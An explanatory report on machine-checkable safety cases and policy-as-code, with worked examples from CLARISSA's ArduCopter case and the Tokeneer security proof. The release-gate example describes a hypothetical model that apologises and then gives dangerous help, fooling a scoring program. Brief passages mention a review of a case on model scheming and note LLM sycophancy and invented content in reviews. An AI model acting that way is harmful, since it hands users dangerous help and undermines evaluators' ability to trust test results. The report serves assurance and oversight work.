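# Machine-checkable safety cases and policy-as-code for AI governance

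## What a computer can check in a safety case or a rule

A machine-checkable safety case is an argument that a system is safe, written so that software can test some of the argument's properties. Policy-as-code means writing rules about what is allowed in a programming or policy language, so that a program can evaluate them automatically. Safety cases and rules have mostly been written in prose for people to read and judge. These documents get long, and a system may change many times between careful readings, whereas an automatic check can run at every change. The value of a passed check depends on what it tested, which varies a good deal.

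People have tried to encode safety arguments, legal obligations and deployment policies. A safety argument is meant to persuade someone that a system is safe enough. An obligation comes from a statute or a technical standard, and the organisation has to show that it complies. A policy is the organisation's own decision about what it may deploy or do, such as which tests a model must pass before customers get it. These categories overlap. For example, a company may adopt a policy because a law requires one, and then cite the policy in its safety case.

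### Safety cases and their parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one type of assurance case, which can argue for any property, such as security. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists three parts of a safety case, which are a precise claim of what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the firm that developed one of the standard notations, gives as examples the claim "Unit testing is complete", the argument "argue by considering safety of subsystems", and a hardware reliability report as evidence.

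Safety cases developed in Britain, largely in response to accidents. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that the nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, note that Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first being that operators should submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations of 1992 put the main recommendations into law.

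Before that, assurance in such industries had usually meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics thought this gave developers too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A developer making a safety case therefore has to argue about outcomes, and can't just list the rules it followed without explaining why following them makes the system safe enough. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have become interested in the method.

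A good case also records doubts about itself. A defeater is a doubt or counter-claim that would undermine a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence if left unanswered. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an old incident report that contradicts "this failure has never occurred". An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference drawn from the evidence, even if the evidence itself is sound. In an example of undercutting from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, a car is doing 80 mph, which suggests that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but the car is on a private road.

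### Two notations

Engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Adelard's Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). They differ mostly in vocabulary and shapes.

| Part of the argument | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| What the author asserts | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| How lower claims support a higher one | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
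| Pointer to a test result or document | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| Conditions and background | Context, assumption and justification | Notes attached to a claim |

GSN has two kinds of link. "SupportedBy" joins a goal to the goals or evidence beneath it, and "InContextOf" joins a goal or strategy to its background. The standard forbids loops, so no goal may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. The standard states that using GSN to present an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument."

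A diagram of boxes and links is easy to convert into data. *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation of the open tool gsn2x, shows GSN arguments as plain text files in which each element has an identifier, a mandatory text field and optional lists of what supports it. Such a file is machine-readable, which means software can parse it, but parsing it does not check its content. It becomes machine-checkable when its author writes it so that software can decide whether stated conditions hold.

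### Rules as code, and the encoding gap

Rules can be converted in a similar way. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes policy-as-code as machine-readable objects that people can version and test and that computers can enforce. In one of its examples, a dataset's owners must sign before anyone can download it. The would-be user collects the signatures and submits them to a policy engine, a program that decides requests according to coded rules. If the signatures are valid, the engine issues an approval, and the environment that holds the data permits the download only after receiving it. Policy-as-code is usually called compliance-as-code when the rules represent legal obligations and the output serves as evidence of compliance. A release gate is an automatic check that a model or software change must pass before deployment.

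Kassem and colleagues count "unique interpretability" among the benefits, and the code does have it, since a well-built engine always gives the same answer to the same input. It is much less clear that the code means what readers take the original rule to mean. The encoding gap is the difference between what a rule or claim means and what its coded version tests. This gap is hard to avoid with legal language, which relies on open-textured terms, words such as "appropriate" or "effective" that require judgement to apply. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" in high-risk systems. A programmer has to replace such a phrase with a number or a list, and the program then enforces the replacement.

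### Four questions

A check on a safety case or a coded rule can answer any of four questions, and mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another causes much confusion.

1. Form: is the document complete and well formed?
2. Currency: do its links point to the current version of the system and of its evidence?
3. Inference: does the conclusion follow from the premises?
4. Truth: are the premises true of the world?

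Form is the easiest thing to check. A program can follow the links in an argument and report circular reasoning, claims with no support, and evidence that supports no claim. The GSN standard recommends such checks before any deeper review, and suggests that tools might automate some of them because they concern only syntax and structure.

If a safety case stores a version identifier for the system and for each piece of evidence, software can compare them and flag evidence that may be out of date. SCSC gives the example of a claim about a new version of some software that rests on tests of the previous version. The old test results may be accurate and still have little bearing on the new claim. This check matters because, as Feakins and colleagues stress, a safety case is supposed to follow a system from early development until its retirement.

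Inference takes the most preparation to check. In GSN, linking a goal to two supporting goals means that if both supporting goals are true, the parent is true. According to *PLACIDUS* (2024), a paper on engineering families of assurance cases, one could verify such steps by translating them into formal logic, but this takes a lot of effort. Part of the work is finding what the author left unsaid. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a hypothetical case which claims that a developer will detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three lower claims support it, covering detection of the attack, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown. Even if each activity keeps to its time limit, the conclusion does not follow, because there may be delays between them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the activities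 happen in sequence and without delay. The conclusion then follows by two elementary rules of logic, one that joins the claims with "and" and one that applies "if these hold, the conclusion holds".

Software can verify a deductive step from its form alone. A proof assistant, which checks every step of a formal proof, can verify very long chains of reasoning, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies automated reasoning to assurance cases. But translating an argument into formal logic can hide some errors. If "incident" means one thing in a lower claim and something else in the top claim, and the person translating the argument uses a single symbol for both, the software will accept the proof.

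Specialists disagree about whether safety arguments should be deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee the conclusion. The GSN standard holds that assurance arguments are generally inductive, with premises that make the conclusion probable, and it warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument". Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, wants every reasoning step above the evidence to be deductive. He objects mainly that inductive steps leave a gap in the reasoning whose size nobody can effectively estimate. Rushby's approach has a clear practical advantage for machine checking, because a logic checker can confirm a step only after someone has supplied the missing assumption as a premise. The assumption is still open to doubt, but it is written down where a reviewer can find and dispute it.

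Software can check form, currency and inference using only the encoded material and files it can compare with that material, but checking truth requires more. Rushby treats the steps from evidence to claims as a matter of knowledge about the world, and he leaves the final decision to human judgement. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method he developed with Robin Bloomfield, accepts that the premises of a case are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, and that its conclusions can be no more certain than those premises.

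Rushby illustrates the difficulty with a small probability model of software testing. The important component is the test oracle, whatever decides whether an output counts as correct. He assumes, among other things, that the specification is 99% likely to be right and that a right specification yields a right oracle 95% of the time. In this model a correct system passes its tests 98.53% of the time, but a faulty one also passes 33.07% of the time. One measure of how well the evidence E separates a true claim C from a false one is

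(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)),

which runs from 0 for useless evidence to 1 for evidence that only a true claim could produce. Here it comes to 0.49. The probability that a system is correct once it has passed is 99.49%, which sounds excellent until one works out that his assumptions already implied about 98.5% before any test. Rushby says that he plucked the numbers from the air, so they are no guide to real failure rates. They do show how a pass can be close to worthless as evidence while the final figure stays high.

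Omission is probably a harder problem, because a missing fact leaves no broken link for software to report. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes "pathological coherence", in which a case is coherent because its writers left out awkward facts or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. Feakins and colleagues use the older phrase "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

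### A release rule, worked through

Suppose a company adopts this rule: "We release no model unless a hazard test run within the last 30 days scored below 20%." The test consists of 500 requests for help with dangerous tasks, and the score is the share of answers that give real help. The company stores the rule, the proposed release and the latest result as data, along with the model's "hash", a fingerprint that software computes from the model's file and that changes if the file changes.

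```
rule:
  test: hazard_test
  max_age_days: 30
  score_below: 0.20

release:
  date: 2026-12-01
  model_hash: 9f3c41

result:
  test: hazard_test
  model_hash: 9f3c41
  run_date: 2026-11-18
  score: 0.12
```

The release gate is a few lines of pseudocode.

```
allow_release(rule, release, result):
    if any field is missing:                     return DENY
    if result.test != rule.test:                 return DENY
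    if result.model_hash != release.model_hash:  return DENY
    age = days from result.run_date to release.date
    if age < 0 or age > rule.max_age_days:       return DENY
    if result.score >= rule.score_below:         return DENY
    return ALLOW
```

Even this small example shows the encoding gap, because the programmer made some decisions that the prose left open. The rule didn't require the test to be on the same version of the model; the line comparing hashes adds that. The programmer also read "a hazard test" literally, as a single test. If the company runs the test five times and submits only the one result below 20%, the gate returns ALLOW, which most readers of the rule would surely not expect.

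The record passes the check on form because every field is present. It also passes the check on currency because the hashes match and the result is 13 days old. The inference to ALLOW is sound because the record meets the rule's conditions for a release. To conclude in a safety case that the model is safe enough to release, the company must add the premise that any model scoring below 20% on this test is safe enough. A logic checker would then accept the argument.

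Now suppose the test is flawed. A scoring program marks any answer that opens with an apology as harmless, and this model tends to apologise and then answer in full. The program counts 60 harmful answers out of 500, which gives the 12% in the record. Two specialists later read the same 500 answers and find that 310 of them, or 62%, give usable help. The test did run on the stated date and file, and it did produce the stated score, so the gate correctly returned ALLOW under the rule as coded. The premise that a low score means a safe model is false, but no field in the record contains evidence for or against it.

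Better scoring would not settle the matter either if the 500 requests are all blunt and real users are more inventive. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* makes the same point about the emergency shutdown it discusses. A successful drill supports the claim only if it resembles real conditions, and staff may not follow the protocol under pressure.

The company could improve the gate by requiring two people to read a random 50 of the answers and agree with the scoring program on at least 95% of them. In this example the program and the specialists disagree on at least half of the answers, so the new condition would almost certainly have stopped the release. Adding it would take one more line of code and some hours of reading. In Rushby's model, adding a check on whether the specification is testable similarly reduces the chance that a faulty system passes, from 33.07% to 13.33%.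 But the new condition relies on the two readers being able to recognise dangerous help, which the company would have to test.

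## A drone's safety case translated into logic

Most software for assurance cases checks their form, such as whether every claim has some support. CLARISSA, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, also tried to check part of their meaning. Engineers at Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas built tools that translate an assurance case into a logic program that a reviewer can query. Their main published example is a case for ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones.

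DARPA mainly wanted certification to go faster. Certifiers have had to re-evaluate a component and its evidence in every system that uses it, according to *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software*, DARPA's description of the programme that included CLARISSA. Certifiers usually approve aviation software by checking that its developers followed DO-178C, a prescriptive standard. *CLARISSA*, a 2023 conference paper by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, says this approach has a good track record but makes it hard to judge how much confidence the software deserves.

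### The case before its translation

The ArduCopter case concerns a battery-powered drone that flies surveillance missions inside a geofence, a boundary set in its software. The top claim is that the software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. Three branches support it: intent, that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want; correctness, that the code meets the specification; and innocuity, that the software has no unacceptable effects. The evidence includes test results, formal verification, reviews, and static analysis, which examines code without running it.

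The team built the case with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which restricts authors to five kinds of argument step. One, decomposition, splits a claim about a system into claims about its parts. Another, concretion, replaces a vague claim such as "is correct" with a more measurable one such as "satisfies DO-178C". Steps should be deductive wherever possible, which often requires a side-claim, such as the one that closed the gap in the seven-day shutdown example. *Assurance 2.0* gives an example in which a developer has shown that the test oracle and the test procedure are sound, and that the tested software is the software it will ship. To conclude that the whole testing process is sound, the developer must add a side-claim that there are no other threats, and support it with something like a hazard analysis.

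A "theory" in Assurance 2.0 is a reusable argument with blanks. The ArduCopter case uses four. One states that a tool T guarantees, by static analysis, that the code C of a software component has property P in environment E. The author fills in the blanks, using the Checker Framework as T and ArduCopter's code as C, and must then supply all the evidence the theory requires. Varadarajan and colleagues compare this to defining a function once in a program and calling it wherever it is needed. They hope specialists will approve common theories in advance, so that reviewers of a particular case only have to judge whether the theory fits.

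Authors also have to search for defeaters, much as safety engineers search for hazards, and keep refuted ones on file because a later reviewer may well have the same doubt. One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, a full argument that the top claim is false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a review team did this for a Google DeepMind case about whether its models can scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own goals. After reading the case independently, the reviewers brainstormed alternatives and developed the three most promising into structured counter-cases.

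Confidence in Assurance 2.0 is not a single number. Varadarajan and colleagues judge it from three perspectives: whether the argument and evidence make a sound positive case, whether people have looked for defeaters and dealt with them, and how much risk the remaining doubts carry. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use four. For a piece of evidence E that supports a claim C, the CLARISSA tools offer two main measures:

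Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The Keynes measure shows how much the evidence raises belief in the claim. The Good measure serves the same purpose as the formula given earlier and uses the same two probabilities. The two measures can give different results. In Rushby's model of software testing, the ratio inside the Good measure is about 3, while the ratio inside the Keynes measure is only about 1.01.

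The tools calculate the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about the claims beneath it. If a claim rests on seven sub-claims and one side-claim, each with a 2% chance of being false, the tools give it a doubt of 16%. This is deliberately cautious, because the chance that at least one of several claims is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, however the claims depend on each other. The method relies on each step being deductive, so that the higher claim can be false only if one of the lower ones is. Even when every individual claim looks well supported, the small doubts can add up to a substantial doubt about the conclusion.

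### From sentences to predicates

To start the translation, the author reduces the text in each box of the diagram to an object, a property and an environment. "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment" becomes the object `arducopter_software`, the property `fit_for_purpose` and the environment `arducopterEnv`.

When a box mentions several objects, the author also has to choose how the properties apply to them. For example, a claim that the high-level and low-level requirements are consistent could mean that they agree with each other, which translates to `consistent(high, low)`, or that neither set contradicts itself, which translates to `consistent(high)` and `consistent(low)`. A reader of the prose might miss the ambiguity, so the translation can be useful before anyone runs a query.

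The software then exports the whole case as a program. A predicate is a statement with slots for objects, such as `consistent(high, low)`. A rule, written `head :- body`, means that the head holds if everything in the body holds. A fact is a rule with no body.

| In the assurance case | In the logic program |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Query |
| Sub-claim or side-claim | Predicate |
| Argument step | Rule |
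| Evidence | Fact |
| Defeater | Constraint that counters a claim |
| Use of a theory | Substitution of particular objects for variables |

In simplified form, the rule for ArduCopter's top claim, which has the identifier C29, looks like this:

```
claimStmt(C29) :-
    claimStmt(C30),
    side_ClaimStmt(S30),
    claim(arducopter_software, fit_for_purpose, arducopterEnv).
```

C30 is the claim that the software has the three properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. S30 is a side-claim about using those properties to show compliance. The last condition is the encoded content of C29 itself. Under the default setting described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, the export adds the content of each box to the program as a fact, so this condition always holds. Whether the query succeeds therefore depends on whether the boxes beneath C29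 are in place and whether any defeater blocks them. The program does not infer fitness for purpose from the meaning of the words in the boxes.

Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, a 2024 workshop paper, that validity "simply reduces to a structural check" because the arguments have such a restricted structure. The diagram must be connected, have a single top claim, and end in evidence or assumptions. People still have to judge whether each step really is deductive and whether the evidence is good enough, so this part of the tool mostly checks the argument's form rather than its inferences.

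### Why there are two queries

The reasoner that runs the queries is called s(CASP). It belongs to answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that copes well with exceptions and incomplete information. s(CASP) works backwards from a query. It looks for a rule whose head matches, tries to prove each condition in the body, and continues until it reaches facts or runs out of rules. It can print the resulting proof as a tree that contains only the statements relevant to the query. (The next case uses a proof assistant, which leaves more of that search to the author.)

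s(CASP) supports two kinds of negation. Negation as failure treats a statement as false when the program has no proof of it, while classical negation requires a proof that the statement is false. Take the statement "the software has a known vulnerability". Under negation as failure, an empty list of vulnerabilities is enough to conclude that there are none. Under classical negation, somebody has to assert it. Negation as failure is a good way to find gaps in a case, but it would be a dangerous basis for a claim of safety.

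Under the rules for CLARISSA that Varadarajan and colleagues set out in 2024, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. A recorded doubt, or defeater, leaves the claim unsupported until someone refutes the doubt, even if nobody has investigated it yet. An ordinary defeater that turns out to be right also leaves the claim unsupported, but it doesn't prove the claim false. If nobody has recorded a defeater, the rules treat the claim as undefeated, so an author gets no warning about a doubt they never thought of.

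s(CASP) prints a proof only if the query for the top claim succeeds, and a bare "no" is little help with a large case. The export therefore includes the negation of the top claim as a second query. The project's slides, *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)*, explain that if the second query succeeds, the reviewer can use its proof tree to find out why the first one failed.

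### Removing one property

An adequacy rule lists the properties that a certain kind of claim needs. For ArduCopter, one such rule requires the same object to have all three of `meets_intent`, `is_correct` and `innocuous`. Here is a stripped-down version:

```
meets_intent(arducopter_software).
is_correct(arducopter_software).
innocuous(arducopter_software).

adequate(X) :- meets_intent(X), is_correct(X), innocuous(X).

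?- adequate(arducopter_software).
```

The first three lines are facts and the last line is the query. s(CASP) substitutes `arducopter_software` for X, finds the three facts and reports success. Now delete the third fact. The query fails, so the reviewer runs `?- not adequate(arducopter_software).` A rule with three conditions fails if any one of them does, and s(CASP) goes through them in turn. The negated query succeeds, with an explanation along these lines:

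```
not adequate(arducopter_software), because
    meets_intent(arducopter_software) holds
    is_correct(arducopter_software) holds
    there is no proof of innocuous(arducopter_software)
```

This result would help in a case with hundreds of boxes, since it identifies both the missing property and the object that lacks it. It shows only that the program contains no statement that the drone is innocuous, not that the drone is dangerous. Typing the line back in makes the check pass without any change to the drone. The published account of this example also calls the property `innocuous` in one sentence and `is_innocuous` in another. In a running program those would be two different properties, and a case that used one would fail a rule that used the other.

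### Consistency, completeness and theories

A consistency rule lists properties that should never occur together. For example, nothing should be both safe and hazardous, or have both "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks". The team wrote such combinations as constraints on the whole program and ran the trivial query `?- true`, which makes s(CASP) report any constraint that the program breaks. Someone has to list the combinations in advance, because nothing else in the program connects "hazardous" with "safe". A misspelling does more harm here than in an adequacy rule, where it causes a false alarm that somebody will investigate. A misspelt constraint never matches anything, so it produces no warning.

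A completeness rule requires every object of a certain type to have a given property. In the ArduCopter example, every assessment had to have the property `process_complete`, and s(CASP) reported that the security assessment lacked it. The program checks only the objects that the author listed beforehand, so it can't report an assessment as incomplete if the author left it off the list.

The check on theories compares each use of a theory with its definition. The properties must match, and each blank must be filled with the right type of thing, so only something listed as a tool can fill a blank for a tool. The team also wrote rules about theories that don't belong together. One rule gives a warning when a case combines requirements testing for DO-178C level C with code coverage for level A. DO-178C grades software by the severity of the failures it could cause, and level A is the most demanding.

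The tools can also rerun when the software changes. Varadarajan and colleagues simulated an update that made the drone's code depend on log4j, a library with a known security flaw. A program tracked which results depended on which files, and it reran the static analysis. The new result no longer supported one of the security properties, so CLARISSA attached a defeater to the affected claim. This goes further than comparing version numbers, which can show that a result is out of date but can't produce a new one.

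### Who writes the rules

In the ArduCopter study, the CLARISSA team wrote both the case and the rules for checking it. The team acknowledges that adequacy rules take a deeper understanding of the field than consistency rules, but says that once someone has written the rules, later versions of a large case are easy to check.

A wrong rule is as easy to reuse as a correct one. Another of the team's adequacy rules concerns testing under DO-178C, and requires that test cases cover the requirements, that the tests pass, and that the tests exercise the structure of the code. Suppose the rule omitted the condition about structure. A set of tests could then cover every requirement and pass without ever running code that contains an unintended function. s(CASP) would report that the evidence was adequate and print an explanation, and it would do the same for every later version. If the rule belonged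 to a theory that specialists had approved in advance, the omission would affect every case that used the theory. A correction would reach all those cases too, and a theory that many people rely on will probably get more expert attention than an argument written for a single product.

An everyday example in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* shows how much depends on what people encode. A father has an assurance case to help him decide whether Tim, a college student, is a safe driver to take his son to a football game. The testimonials praise Tim's driving, but they also mention a minor accident that isn't in the official record. That accident contradicts a claim that Tim has had none. No claim covers the condition of Tim's car. An attentive father could spot both problems by reading. The translated case would reveal the contradiction only if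 somebody had read the testimonials and encoded the accident, and the missing claim only if somebody had written a rule requiring a roadworthy car.

It matters to a regulator who writes the rules. If the developer writes both the rules and the case, a pass shows that the developer met its own standard. A pass would be more informative if the regulator or another independent body wrote the rules.

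### Evidence that the tools help

The published evidence is thin. The team reports positive feedback from authors and evaluators in avionics and nuclear case studies, but gives no figures. Neither paper by Varadarajan and colleagues includes a controlled comparison of, for example, whether reviewers find more flaws or finish sooner with the tools than without them. The log4j update was a simulation, and the team used the missing innocuity property to illustrate the output. The team did record real doubts about the ArduCopter case, mostly about weak justifications and missing evidence, but the 2023 paper describes people finding these and does not mention s(CASP) finding any.

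Industry and government are showing signs of interest. Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* describes ArcCert, a Lockheed Martin tool that also came out of work with DARPA and that builds assurance cases as software is developed. Its users report saving time and effort, but again give no numbers. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) describes a follow-on project with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announces Vanderbilt University's public portal for tools from the DARPA programme. With the tools available, a proper trial wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could plant known flaws in a set of assurance cases, give the tools to half of the reviewers, and count the flaws each group finds.

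### Language models as translators, authors and critics

Entering an object, a property and an environment for every box is slow, so the CLARISSA team added language models to do it. In 2024, Bloomfield reported that the models were about 96% accurate on anonymised claims from real cases. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) reports a later test in which Google's Gemini Pro turned 285 real claims into triples of subject, verb and object, then back into English for comparison with the originals. Of these, 101 (35%) matched directly, 148 (52%) kept their meaning with small differences, and 36 (13%) had their meaning altered or lost. For instance, "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and a clause about what was "necessary to support safe operations" disappeared. The claims and the scoring may have differed between the two tests,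 so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the models got worse. But at a rate of 13%, a case with 100 claims would contain about 13 whose meaning had been altered or lost, and s(CASP) would reason from all of them.

Translating the logic back into English doesn't catch every error. One of the claims was a heading, "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply a verb. If the right verb is "is performed" and the model chooses "is adequate", the English version will repeat "is adequate", and a reader comparing it with the original heading may well miss the mistake. This is a serious error in a safety case, because it turns a claim that someone did a threat assessment into a claim that the assessment was good enough. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the comparison would still be poor at revealing them.

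Researchers have also used language models to draft assurance cases, but CLARISSA's Synthesis Assistant relies mostly on theories and logical rules. It assembles possible cases from a formalised top claim, a description of the system, and the available theories, defeaters and evidence. Bloomfield tried the approach on HARDENS, a demonstration of a safety system for nuclear reactors, and found that ten generic theories could explain the core of the case. He thinks reviewers should concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system, and calls the rest "knitting". He also worries that generating cases automatically could leave engineers with a poorer understanding of their system, because they may gain that understanding by struggling to write a good case. Decision-makers may also find such cases hard to understand, a problem that comes up again with frontier AI models.

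Searching for defeaters looks like a safer job for a language model. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, argues that an invented defeater creates false doubt, whereas invented support would create false confidence. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, lists sycophancy and "indifference for the truth" among the failings of language models, and both would surely do more damage in an argument for safety than in a list of objections. Gohar and colleagues published an early tool for finding defeaters, CoDefeater, in 2024. Viger's talk reports a study, also first published in 2024, in which three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters and eight practitioners used the method while developing cases. About 52% of the defeaters were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% contained inventions beyond repair. The practitioners added about 32% of the defeaters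 to their cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the model, which suggests that each catches some that the other misses. Eight people is a small sample, though, and the share that engineers accept is only a rough guide to how much the defeaters matter.

Bloomfield's own experiment gives some reason for caution. He had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro extract claims from a report on HARDENS and propose defeaters. The two models raised many of the same concerns, such as missing or incorrect links between documents. They found the general class of the defeater he judged most important, but not the defeater itself. He also tried to estimate the total number of defeaters, using a method that biologists use to count fish. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ items, with m in common, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. This gave about 70 for the full lists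 and about 30 for the most important entries, but Bloomfield says the numbers aren't meaningful. Two models with similar training data are likely to overlap more than independent searchers would, which raises m and makes the estimate too low.

He worries more than Viger about false doubts. Almost anything can be a defeater, and a long, persuasive list can overwhelm reviewers or "displace actual thinking effort". Someone has to read every suggestion, even if practitioners reject two out of three.

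*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as reviewers of complete safety cases. Four models each judged four published cases, including one for a patient-controlled pain relief pump, on four criteria. With three styles of prompt and five repetitions, this made 960 reviews. Agreement between the models' scores was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa probably understates how close the scores were, because it counts a 2 and a 3 as full disagreement, and the average scores all lay between 2.5 and 3.75 on a five-point scale.

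One of the researchers then rated all the reviews and found most of them informative when the prompt included step-by-step instructions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support, and suggested pump tests and hazard analyses that could provide it. But every model sometimes invented things, including elements that weren't in the case, and some reviews missed duplicate identifiers even though the prompt told the model to list them all. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews. Ordinary code can find duplicate identifiers and unsupported claims more reliably, leaving the model to suggest evidence that might fill the gaps.

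## A security case inside a proof assistant

The logic program for ArduCopter recorded that certain evidence existed but did not contain the evidence. The assurance case for Tokeneer, an access-control system built for the US National Security Agency (NSA), uses mathematical proofs as some of its evidence. The proof assistant Isabelle checks both the proofs and the document that cites them. The case argues for security rather than safety, but the method is the same.

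### An experiment in building software

The NSA first built Tokeneer to study how fingerprints and smart cards could control access. It protects an enclave, a locked area containing workstations. At the door, a user presents a smart card, or "token", holding certificates for their identity, privileges and fingerprint. The ID station checks the certificates, compares the stored fingerprint with the user's finger, and unlocks the door once the user has taken the token back. A guard can override the lock.

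The agency later had the British company Praxis rebuild the ID station using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software. It wanted to know whether a developer could reach level 5 of the Common Criteria, a security standard with seven levels of assurance, at a reasonable cost. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that the job took 260 person-days. The developers wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. They wrote the 9,939-line core program in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed so that tools can prove properties of the code. Independent testers found no defects in the core.

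### What SACM adds

Praxis left behind a large set of separate documents, including requirements, specifications, proofs and test plans. In *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues rebuilt part of this material as one Isabelle document. They organised it using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), the standard data model for assurance cases. SACM covers what GSN and CAE can express and adds some features that those notations have little support for.

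SACM adds a record of where evidence came from. A GSN diagram shows a proof as a labelled circle, while SACM can also store the proof's version and date, the person who produced it, and the tool they used. SACM also treats the link between two claims as a separate assertion, so a reviewer can accept both claims but dispute the step between them. Every assertion has a status, such as "assumed", "defeated" or "needs support".

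In Isabelle/SACM, the author writes each claim, link and piece of evidence as a command, and Isabelle checks it as the author types. It reports an error if a link has no target, if a claim refers to something that doesn't exist, or if the author uses a document where the standard requires a claim. If a change to the system's model breaks a proof, anything that refers to that proof also fails. This is a better way to check that the case is up to date than comparing version numbers, because Isabelle reruns the proof.

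Isabelle verifies the proofs step by step, but it only checks that the argument around them is well formed. Foster and colleagues kept the argument's claims outside Isabelle's logic, because putting them inside would have left no room for informal reasoning and explanation.

### From a sentence to a theorem

Tokeneer has six security requirements. Under the first, SFR1, the latch may be unlocked only if the station has either a user's token or an administrator's token with the role of guard. The user's token must have either a valid authorisation certificate, or three valid certificates and a matching fingerprint.

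To turn this into a formula, the team used weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a program for some result is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the result. For example, if the program adds 1 to x and the desired result is x > 5, the weakest precondition is x > 4. Here the program is one step of the ID station and the result is an unlocked latch. Starting from a locked latch, Isabelle confirmed that there are two ways to get there, which in slightly shortened form are:

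```
user entry:      status = waitingRemoveTokenSuccess
                 and userTokenPresence = absent

guard override:  enclaveStatus = waitingStartAdminOp
                 and adminTokenPresence = present
                 and currentAdminOp = overrideLock
                 and rolePresent is not empty
```

The formal requirement, FSFR1, is that whenever either condition holds, the credentials demanded by SFR1 are in order. The user-entry condition doesn't mention a certificate or a fingerprint, so the proof needs further facts about the system. These come from invariants, conditions that every operation preserves. Under one invariant, if the station is waiting for the user to remove the token, it has already accepted an authorisation certificate or a fingerprint. Others establish that an administrator's role matches the token and that only a guard may override the lock. Isabelle checked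 that the station's operations preserve the invariants, and FSFR1 then followed.

Some of these invariants were missing from the Praxis specification or too weak, as the original developers knew. They had argued for the security requirements partly in prose, and thought that including the invariants would "add little to the assurance of correctness" for the time it took. Foster and colleagues could add them because automated proof had since improved so much.

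Translating the sentence also required someone to choose what it meant. SFR1 says the station must "possess" a token, but the user-entry condition requires the token to be absent, since the door opens only after the user has removed it. In the formal version, "possess" has to mean that the station remembers the data from the last token, which is a sensible reading.

### Back into the case

The theorem then becomes evidence in the security case. With the wording simplified, the central part looks like this:

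```
Claim FSFR1_V1 assumed     "FSFR1 is a valid formalisation of SFR1"
Claim SFR1_Formalisation   "The station satisfies SFR1"
Claim FSFR1_Verified       "FSFR1 holds whenever the invariants hold"
```

Evidence  FSFR1_E1   source: FSFR1_Proof         target: FSFR1_Verified
Inference SFR1_S1    source: SFR1_Formalisation  target: FSFR1_Verified
```

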